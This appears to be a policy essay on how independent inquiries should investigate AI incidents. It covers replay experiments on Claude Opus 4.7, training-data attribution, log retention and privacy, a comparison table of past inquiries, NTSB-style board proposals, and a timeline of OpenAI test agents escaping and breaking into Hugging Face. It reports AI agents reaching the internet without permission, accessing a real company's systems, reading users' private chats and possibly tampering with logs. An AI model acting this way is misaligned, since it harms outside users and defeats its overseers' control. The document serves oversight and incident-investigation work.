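Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Anthropic replayed the incident, changing one detail at a time. In the unaltered replays, the model went on to access the company's systems about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a registration record showing the company was an established business barely changed the rate (67 per cent). A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut it to 23 per cent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Permission therefore seems to have mattered much more to the model's behaviour than whether the company was real.

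Such experiments can give wrong results. A new sentence may change more than the investigators intended, two causes may have an effect only together, or a change may be too weak to test the idea. Restarting midway also carries over the agent's earlier conduct. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when placed immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when placed three turns earlier. Anthropic also used AI graders to classify the results, so it trusts comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages.

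Small numbers also cause problems. Suppose an agent deleted a customer's database, and investigators suspect the cause was a line in its prompt telling it not to interrupt the user with questions. They rerun the task 100 times with the original prompt and 100 times without that line. The agent deletes the database in 12 of the runs with the line and 2 of the runs without it.

The line very probably makes deletion more likely. The estimated increase is 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 18. If the line had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise in about 1 in 100 such experiments, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts.

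The deletion rate is six times as high with the line, which gives an attributable fraction of five sixths. But with so few deletions, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 26, and the fraction could be as low as about a quarter, so the investigators could not yet say that the line was more likely than not responsible for the customer's loss. If 1,000 reruns of each prompt gave the same rates, the fraction would lie between about 73 and 90 per cent, and they would have much stronger evidence that it was.

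The experiment does not show that the line was the only cause, since the agent left the database alone in 88 runs with the line and deleted it in two runs without it. It also does not show the agent's motive or how often it deletes databases for other customers with different tasks. The investigators should test a harmless edit as a control and report how many other changes they tried. If they tried 20 changes that had no effect, the chance of getting at least one result this striking by luck would be nearly one in five.

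### Searching the training data and retraining

Reruns can show what triggered a behaviour, but not where the tendency came from. To find its source, investigators can search the training data for examples that rewarded similar conduct, remove them and train the model again. If the behaviour becomes rarer, those examples were probably part of the cause.

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri looked for the source of a harmful behavior in the training data of OLMo 2 7B, a small model whose developers published that data. After a late stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model had begun to obey harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between refusing and obeying, then ranked the training pairs by how closely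 they matched that difference. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the harmful answer was marked as preferred.

Removing the top 30,000 of about 378,000 pairs and repeating that stage of training cut harmful responses by 63 per cent. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the top-ranked pairs cut harmful responses by 78 per cent, with a small loss in maths ability. Twenty other AI models had written the answers, and removing all the pairs from the four worst cut harmful responses by 84 per cent. The researchers also removed pairs at random to check whether training on less data would have the same effect.

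This is stronger evidence than finding a suspicious example, because it tests what happens without that example. But the researchers only had to repeat one stage of training on a small model. Doing the same for a leading model would cost far more and need the developer's cooperation. The behaviour may also have many sources. Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reading of evidence and found no single root cause. Examples of the behaviour appeared in the training runs but did not become more common as training went on, so Anthropic thinks its training did not directly encourage it. Outsiders would need the same records to check this.

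### Keeping logs and protecting users

All these methods work better if developers keep every record, but users have good reasons to want their conversations deleted. People tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships, and an agent's log may also contain passwords and private files. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. An investigation that starts two months after an incident could therefore find no records left.

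Removing names does not fully protect people's privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that companies had anonymised, and they accept that collecting less data makes incidents harder to trace. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) treats the trade-off between forensic evidence and privacy as an unsolved research problem.

Ezell and colleagues propose a short default storage period that developers extend if an incident needs further investigation, and longer storage for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on someone noticing the incident before the period ends. Facebook could preserve the Myanmar army's pages because it knew which ones it was removing, whereas Anthropic did not know about the January break-in for months.

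The privacy argument against keeping transcripts is much weaker for internal tests, which produced the incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Transcripts of these tests usually contain no customer conversations, so developers could keep them for years with little harm to anyone's privacy. They can still hold other people's data if an agent breaks out of its test environment. Opus 4.7, for example, downloaded the email addresses of the affected company's users and read some of their chat histories. Those users had never agreed to share anything with Anthropic, and the evidence of what the model did to them includes their private messages.

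## What an independent AI incident inquiry would need

No inquiry in this table combined all the company records it needed, the legal power to demand missing ones, and the freedom to publish its findings.

| Inquiry | Access to evidence | Power to compel | Who set the scope | Who controlled publication | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission on Myanmar | Witnesses abroad, public posts | None | Human Rights Council | The mission | 17 months | Facebook removed army pages the same day; their reach stayed unknown |
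| UN Mechanism's study of 43 Facebook pages | Facebook's records of the pages | None | Human Rights Council | The Mechanism, if its sources consented | 5½ years after Facebook removed the pages | Linked the pages to the army; evidence in the genocide case |
| BSR's Myanmar study | Facebook staff and policies, without full data | None | Agreed with Facebook | BSR wrote the text; Facebook released it | 6 months | Advice, some of which Facebook followed |
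| Commons committee on false news | Facebook emails from a lawsuit | Orders, hard to enforce abroad | The committee | The committee | 18 months | Published the emails |
| Delhi Assembly committee | Two Facebook witnesses | Summons, which the Supreme Court narrowed | The Assembly | The committee | 21 months after the riots | Still had no company records |
| 6 January committee | Company documents, former staff | Subpoena | House of Representatives | Committee leaders | Over a year | Memo on the platforms unpublished until it leaked |
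| Southport inquiry, phase one | Account data, company witnesses | Notices, with prosecution for refusal | Home Secretary | The chair | 12 months | 67 recommendations; government agreed with all |
| Christchurch royal commission | Interview with the attacker, public agencies | Yes | Government, which excluded platforms | The commission, which suppressed much evidence | 20 months | Found heavy YouTube use; could not examine YouTube |
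| New York attorney general on Buffalo | Platforms' internal policies | Subpoena | Attorney general | Attorney general | 5 months | Proposed new laws |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers | None | OpenAI | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions | 4 weeks | Reconstructed the attack; could not examine missed warnings |
| METR at Anthropic (not an incident) | Internal data, about 15 staff | None | METR, within the access it was given | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | 11 weeks | An estimate whose main evidence is hidden |
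| Letters from members of Congress | The companies' replies | None used | The members | The members | 3 weeks for OpenAI's first reply | No logs |
| Alabama attorney general's subpoena | Whatever OpenAI hands over | Subpoena | Attorney general | Attorney general | Began August 2026 | Nothing public |

Inquiries that chose their own questions and published freely mostly lacked the company's internal records. Investigators with inside access usually had the company's consent, and the company then kept some control over what they asked or wrote. The 6 January committee and the Southport inquiry came closest to having both access and independence, but the committee's leaders left out most of what their staff had found about the platforms, and X withheld the attacker's posts and messages. METR and Redwood Research worked much faster than any public inquiry, largely because OpenAI gave them access.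 An independent inquiry would need a right to that kind of access.

### Opening an inquiry and saving the evidence

Neither the developer nor a minister whom an inquiry might embarrass should decide whether it opens. A law can set the trigger instead, but the existing definitions of an incident would make poor triggers. California officials decided that their state's definition did not cover the Hugging Face hack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, describes a similar problem in Europe. It points out that legislators wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems and never adapted it when they added rules for the underlying models. Of the harms that definition lists, the hack could plausibly count only as serious harm to property or the environment.

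A better trigger would be broad but lead at first only to a short review. Whenever an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm, or acted outside its developer's control, a few investigators would spend up to two weeks finding out what happened. They would open a full inquiry if the system had harmed outsiders or hidden its actions, or if staff had missed warnings. Reports from victims, employees and foreign governments should count as much as the developer's, since Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did.

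Investigators also need the power to issue a preservation order on the first day, without waiting for a court. Facebook preserved the Myanmar army's pages by choice, and the 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 could only ask it to keep its records. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that none fully specifies what a company must preserve when someone halts an AI system, or when the company may restart it.

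An order to preserve evidence can come too late even if it is issued immediately. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder, which stored only two hours of audio, kept running and overwrote the sounds of the accident. Boeing had already overwritten its security footage from the previous September, when workers reinstalled the panel without its bolts. AI developers therefore need a standing duty to keep transcripts of risky internal tests, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem.

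The order should cover transcripts, network logs, staff messages and a working copy of the exact model with its settings. The developer should give the inquiry a digital fingerprint of each file. The developer must still be free to shut down a dangerous system at once.

### Investigators and their questions

METR and Redwood Research needed free access to OpenAI's models to do their analysis. A permanent body with its own budget would not have to ask the company it was investigating for such help. Legislators could fund it through taxes or a levy on every large developer. The amount each company pays should not depend on what the investigators find.

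The choice of members matters too. In Delhi, the chairman announced his conclusion before hearing from Facebook. Members should hold no shares in AI companies and should declare any job offers from them, as METR did. They should also be separate from government laboratories that test AI. According to LawAI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, announced serious failures to contain AI agents that summer. If the institute investigated accidents in other people's tests, that record would raise doubts about its fairness.

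The investigators should write their own terms of reference within a mandate set by law. OpenAI's terms kept the August investigators from asking about the early warnings, and New Zealand's government kept the Christchurch commissioners from examining any platform. The developer should be able to comment on the draft terms, but the investigators should make the final decision. They should publish the terms and any later changes, with reasons for the changes.

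The inquiry's terms of reference should cover managers' decisions as well as the system's behaviour. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer rights group, told Congress that the Hugging Face incident "arose from decisions OpenAI made" while developing and evaluating its system. The August investigators had no mandate to test that claim. The company also deserves some protection, because a demand for "all documents", like Alabama's, is likely to lead to years of argument. A fair rule would let investigators trace any cause of the incident as far back as it goes, but not pursue unrelated matters.

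### Access to people, logs and the model

Investigators should be able to interview employees privately, without a manager present, and to compel testimony from anyone who refuses. The law should forbid companies from punishing staff who answer. Investigators should include former employees from the start, because former Twitter employees gave the 6 January investigators their clearest account of ignored warnings at the company. An inquiry should be free to publish what a witness said without the company's confirmation, which Apollo's agreement with OpenAI does not allow. It should still look for corroboration, and say so if it finds none.

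Records are a separate problem because the company does the searching. X and OpenAI both supplied incomplete records at first. A senior employee should have to certify how staff ran each search, and face a penalty for a false statement. Investigators should check one kind of record against another, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. Where possible, the investigators' own engineers should run the searches.

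They also need the model itself, which the August investigators could not run. An inquiry should be able to order the developer to restore a model inside a sealed environment, where investigators can supervise a rerun of the incident. Without that power, a country would depend on the developer's own experiments. Anthropic's were careful, but nobody outside the company could repeat them.

Investigators and the developer should both know in advance how the inquiry will handle secrets. The most sensitive material, such as the model's weights, should stay on the developer's premises, and investigators should leave with notes and a sealed copy of the logs. Staff who leak should face criminal penalties. Important evidence that the inquiry cannot publish should go into a confidential annex for regulators and a few legislators. This would have avoided much of the dispute between Anthropic and the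 British committee that asked for METR's unredacted report. The annex would also protect the people whose private messages Anthropic's model read after breaking into a company.

### Findings and replies

The inquiry should establish events and decisions on the balance of probabilities, a higher standard than the UN's "reasonable grounds". Transcripts and logs usually make this easier than it was for the UN mission on Myanmar, which relied heavily on witnesses' memories.

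The report should treat causes separately, because rerunning a model shows how often a behaviour occurs and seldom gives a plain yes or no. It should give the rate of the behaviour with and without the suspected cause, the number of runs and the range of uncertainty, and word its conclusion to match those results. Investigators should also avoid announcing causes before they have finished. Darusman's remark that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar is better known than his mission's later, more careful finding.

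Before publication, the developer would have perhaps two weeks to propose redactions, and the investigators would decide on each one. If the developer disagreed, it could ask a judge to rule quickly. The report would include a redaction statement giving the kind of material removed, who requested the removal and whether it affected a finding. METR was honest on all these points in its statement about Anthropic, but Anthropic had the final say over the redactions.

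Finally, each company or agency that receives a recommendation should have to publicly accept or reject it within 90 days, giving reasons and a date for any action. A deadline would not force anyone to act, but it would make it harder to leave proposals "under assessment", as Meta did, or to answer them with a review, as British ministers did after the Southport inquiry.

### Two American boards

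The NTSB, which investigates American air accidents, already works much this way. It can subpoena records and witnesses, but it relies heavily on the companies involved. It makes the aircraft's manufacturer, the airline and others with technical knowledge "parties" to an investigation. The parties supply engineers who help collect the facts, and they may propose findings. They may not send lawyers or insurers, and the NTSB's staff and members decide what the evidence means.

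This arrangement gives the board expertise it could not afford to employ, but it also gives a company an early view of the case against it. After the Alaska Airlines accident, Boeing took about two months to name the workers on the team that had handled the panel, and did so only after the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained to the Senate. In June 2024 the NTSB found that Boeing had also given reporters non-public information about the investigation. It withdrew Boeing's access to further evidence but let it remain a party. An AI body should be able to impose the same sanction, because it would need the developer's engineers to explain how a test worked, and those engineers might have made the mistakes it was examining.

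Federal law bars anyone suing for damages over an accident from using the NTSB's report as evidence, though victims can still use investigators' factual records in court. The rule lets the board explain a cause without deciding who should pay, and gives companies less reason to dispute the report's wording. A similar rule should suit AI inquiries well, provided regulators can still act on the report.

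The board's weakness is that it can only recommend changes. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided over Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB (2026) made 74 findings and 50 safety recommendations, and the House Armed Services Committee's *Aviation Safety Bill to Address Factors in DCA Crash* (2026) presents a bill that addresses all 50 recommendations. But Shepardson's *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (2026) reported that in July the chair, Homendy, was still urging lawmakers to end a months-long standoff over competing measures.

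The final report on the collision took almost 13 months. An AI developer might replace a model several times in that period, so an AI inquiry would need to publish early. The NTSB usually issues a short preliminary report within about 30 days and can make urgent recommendations before it knows the full cause.

The Cyber Safety Review Board shows what a government inquiry can do with much less power. President Joe Biden ordered it created in 2021 to review major cyberattacks. Its members, federal officials and security experts from companies, served part-time and could not subpoena anyone. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company, told a U.S. Senate hearing that the board should be "a critical line in our defenses" against state-backed hackers.

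Its best-known review concerned Chinese hackers who broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023 and read the messages of senior American officials. The board concluded in April 2024 that the break-in "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had said in September 2023 that it had probably worked out how the hackers stole a crucial digital key. By November it had admitted to the board that this account was inaccurate, but it corrected its public statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

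An inquiry without subpoena power can produce a severe report if the company cooperates. Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate, since the US government was both a victim and an important customer. A developer with less to lose could have refused.

How the board ended is the better argument for establishing such a body by law. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed its members, along with those of the Department of Homeland Security's other advisory committees, before they could finish reviewing a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. The board had been created by executive order, so the administration could dismiss its members without asking Congress.

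### Proposals for an investigating body

In September 2026, Arnold and Llerena of LawAI proposed a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their argument that no agency has "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the hack's technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. The investigator could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, investigations would open only on clear triggers and stay "bound to the incident", the law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would take priority over others.

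These are sensible limits, and most of them appear in the design above. A single lead agency would spare developers from answering Alabama, Congress and a federal board separately. But it should not stop states from enforcing their own laws, because a weak federal inquiry could then block a stronger state one. The two also leave open who would appoint the members, which matters given the fate of the Cyber Safety Review Board.

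The most detailed bill comes from Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, whose members the president would appoint and the Senate confirm for five-year terms. No more than three could belong to the same party. The board could subpoena witnesses, would employ engineers and digital forensic experts, and would examine near misses. It would not assign legal fault.

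Markey's bill would fix the Cyber Safety Review Board's main weaknesses, but its criteria for starting a review may be too narrow. According to Johnson, the board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company that hosts AI models, so the attack on it might not qualify. The board could perhaps review that attack under another of its tasks, investigating weaknesses in the AI supply chain. An AI system that helped someone commit a massacre without hacking anything would probably fall outside the board's remit.

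In November, a bipartisan group of legislators proposed a cyber and AI review board and safeguards for the government's own AI agents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The idea of copying the NTSB has also spread to other fields. A bill with one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor would create a board to investigate major disasters (AIP, 2026, *National Weather Safety Board Act*).

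Other bills would give the government information or emergency powers without creating an investigator:

- The AI Incident Reporting Act, from the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to PYMNTS. The department would have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious.
- The FRONTIER Act would combine incident reports with independent audits and an emergency power. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that it would also override state law in three areas.
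- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, as Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported.
- A draft from Sen. Warner's office (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board as part of a scheme for testing models before release.

The emergency bills would work better alongside an investigating body, because a shutdown order issued without a preservation order could destroy evidence. None of the bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In December, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) described Democrats who want new rules and Republicans who complain that the government isn't enforcing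 the laws it has. An investigating body might appeal to both, because it would establish facts without adding rules on how developers build models.

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, has concentrated on incidents that affect several countries. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026), a report from the group argues that existing ways of sharing information about such risks and responding to them are inadequate, and proposes six pillars of cross-border AI incident infrastructure. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, which the report's co-author Caio Machado wrote with Gomez, adds that a threshold for international action is useless unless it is clear who holds the necessary data at each stage. This also applies to national triggers, including California's test for deception.

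### The design applied to the Hugging Face dates

The table assumes that the law gave a developer 72 hours to report, as New York's will from 2027, and that the investigating body already had staff.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What would have differed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission | A report would have opened a short review and saved the transcripts |
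| 27 June | Responders advised against stopping the test | A report would have been due by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI took a compromised system offline, then resumed testing | Investigators would have had a copy of the system and could have urged OpenAI to wait |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Probably nothing, if the earlier steps had failed |
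| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion from an unknown source | The body could have asked every large developer to search its logs that day |
| 20 July | OpenAI copied the message board | The copy would have come with the previous week's transcripts, to check for tampering |
| 29 July | OpenAI and the investigators agreed terms | The terms would have started in May and covered managers, safeguards and training |
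| 26 August | Two reports appeared | A preliminary report would have appeared around then, with the full one months later |

The largest possible gain is in May and June, but it is also the least certain, because someone at OpenAI would have had to recognise the activity as reportable, and the company's leaders later said they had not understood the message board. A review in May might also have treated one agent's escape as a minor fault. Even if investigators had been at OpenAI by early July, they could only have recommended a pause, unless another authority had the power to order one. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after the behaviour came to light. An inquiry could at least have established who decided to continue and what they knew.

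The gains after 16 July are much more certain because they depend only on investigators having the right to ask questions and keep evidence, not on anyone spotting a danger early. The public would have waited longer for a final report but would have learned about the missed warnings from someone other than OpenAI.

### Objections

Developers will object that an inquiry could expose trade secrets. This concern is serious for evidence about training methods, which rivals could copy, but much less so for most evidence about an incident, such as permissions, alerts and managers' decisions. The NTSB handles a similar problem under a law that lets it publish trade secrets only to protect health and safety, normally after hearing from the company. The same rule would work for AI, though readers would sometimes have to accept a finding about training without seeing the evidence for it.

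An investigating body could become a target for hackers, since its files might describe working attacks and weaknesses in other companies' systems. Delaying publication of technical details until the affected companies had fixed those weaknesses would reduce this risk. Keeping model weights on the developer's premises would also reduce it, but would leave investigators partly dependent on computers that the agents might have tampered with. The sealed copy of the logs is worth the extra risk, because without it nobody could show that the evidence had changed.

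Compulsory inquiries might also make companies less candid. OpenAI published more about the hack than any law required, and Anthropic found its own incidents by voluntarily searching its transcripts. Lawyers who expect an inquiry might advise a company to write less down or not to look for incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists the difficulty of encouraging disclosure among its main findings.

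Aviation gives some reason to hope that compulsory investigations can coexist with voluntary reporting. American pilots and other staff have sent confidential safety reports to a NASA programme since the 1970s, alongside the NTSB's compulsory investigations, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. An AI law could similarly reduce penalties for prompt reporting and require companies to search test transcripts regularly, so that they gained nothing by not looking. Companies would probably still be somewhat less candid in the first years, but that would be acceptable because voluntary disclosure did not explain why OpenAI's test had continued.

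Prosecutors may want the same witnesses and records as the inquiry. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, so this could have happened in 2026. When the US attorney general decides that a crash may have been an intentional crime, the NTSB must give the FBI priority, but it can continue its own work. An AI body could follow this rule. It could give prosecutors transcripts and logs but keep any statement it compelled from an employee out of a case against that person. Delay would remain a problem, as it was in Southport, where the inquiry began only after the attacker had gone to prison. The preservation order should therefore take effect at once, even if the interviews have to wait.

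The shortage of experts may be the hardest objection to answer. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face hack could not read all of their own analysis, and any new body would recruit from the same small field as METR and Apollo. Still, the number of investigators needed is manageable. If a country had six serious AI incidents a year and each took eight people four months, it would need 16 full-time investigators. The developer's engineers could explain its systems, as parties do for the NTSB, and outside specialists could join for particular cases. But evaluators embedded in a company should not investigate it, which would rule out some of the best-qualified people.

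Any national body would be limited in investigating incidents that cross borders. OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by the Australian government's social services agency in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, according to Johnson's September report, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company sent its findings to a general government email inbox on 10 September. Australia had an interest in the evidence, but the records belonged to an American company. In December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images of real people an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain opened an investigation, and France widened an existing one. Just Security calls this a "textbook case of fragmented response".

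Countries could divide the work of an AI inquiry much as they do under aviation treaties. The country where a crash happens usually leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative. For AI, the developer's home country would be better placed to lead, since it can compel the developer to hand over records. Each country with victims could send an investigator to take part and ask questions. Chatham House argues that international bodies could adopt crisis protocols without waiting for a treaty, and suggests that the UN's digital technology office write one for cross-border AI incidents.

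A protocol would not override national security law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, including access by the company's own foreign employees, as Perez describes. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone until the government relented. An Australian investigator could not have rerun either model that month, however good the agreement between the two countries. Any agreement would need an exemption for accredited investigators, which the American government would have to grant.
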